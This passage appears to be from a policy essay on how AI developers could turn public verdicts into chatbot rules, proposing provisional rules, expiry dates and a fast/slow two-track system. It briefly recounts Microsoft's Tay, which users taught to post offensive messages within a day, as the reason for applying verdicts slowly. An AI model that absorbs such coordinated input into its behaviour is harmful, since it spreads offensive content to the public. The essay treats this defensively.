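The formula treats a verdict as right or wrong from the start, but for some norms, people may not yet have a settled view to measure. Few people had thought about whether a chatbot should act as a romantic partner until chatbots could do it well. A fast verdict would record first reactions, and the chatbot's behavior might then shape what people come to see as normal. Tang raises the related concern that AI systems used throughout public life will begin to redefine what a society accepts as truth.

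With time for discussion, people can also consider things they miss when they judge one answer at a time. OpenAI acknowledged that participants in its survey could judge erotic content without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance on AI. It called for methods that give people more context and time to deliberate.

But until the public decides, the chatbot follows a rule its developer chose, and that rule can shape opinion just as much as a new one. If the existing rule is bad, the harm continues for as long as the public deliberates. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to prefer rules that are easy to change, but not to favor the old rule over the new one.

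More time would not necessarily remove a community's prejudices either. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), which proposes training models on what a community tends to accept, warns that this approach reproduces the community's norms, including harmful ones, and reflects the people who remain in it. The same could happen with rolling input from volunteers. People who rated collaborative notes averaged 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for those who rated other notes, and were more polarized.

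### Provisional rules, expiry dates and two tracks

A developer could collect views continuously without applying every verdict immediately. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests this for AI systems that learn norms from users' reactions, to protect against what it calls "the Tay problem". Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. Applying verdicts more slowly gives the developer time to notice such an attack.

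A provisional rule would take effect after an early verdict, but lapse unless a larger or more representative group confirmed it by a deadline. Community Notes already works a little like this, since X can display a note within hours but locks its status only after two weeks. If the deadline were also two weeks, a mistake could last at most 14 days. In the example with equal benefit and harm, waiting for a better first verdict would then be worthwhile only if it took less than 2.6 days.

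This works only if the developer can remove the rule quickly, so the rule should go in the system prompt, not into new training. The confirmation also needs new evidence, because the same active volunteers will probably repeat their mistake if they just vote again.

An expiry date addresses a different problem, old rules that nobody reviews. Each rule would lapse after, say, a year unless people renewed it. For a specification with 200 rules, this would mean about four renewals a week, which is manageable. But requiring fresh agreement each time could remove good rules as well as bad ones. If half the rules up for renewal lapsed each time for lack of agreement, only an eighth would remain after three rounds. The developer would also have to decide what replaces a rule that lapses. Expiry dates therefore suit temporary rules best, such as special guidance for an election or a fix for one version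 of a model.

With two tracks, the developer would sort norms by how much harm a mistake could do and how easy it would be to reverse. The fast track could handle tone, formatting and guidance on current events, with verdicts in hours or days. The slow track could handle safety rules and basic principles, with months of discussion by a representative group like the one in Taiwan. Ratings from the fast track could show that group which principles cause trouble in practice.

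OpenAI's Model Spec already separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the higher levels of authority. The fast track could be limited to defaults, so that people who disliked a new rule could still turn it off.

The weak point is deciding which track a question belongs on. Whether a chatbot should mention crime statistics when someone asks about immigration could seem like a detail of style, but it also affects whether the answer is fair. People who want a quick change have a reason to call such a question minor. One safeguard would be to move a question to the slow track whenever a substantial share of either camp asked for it. Either side could then delay a change but not block it, provided the slow track had to reach a decision by a fixed date.
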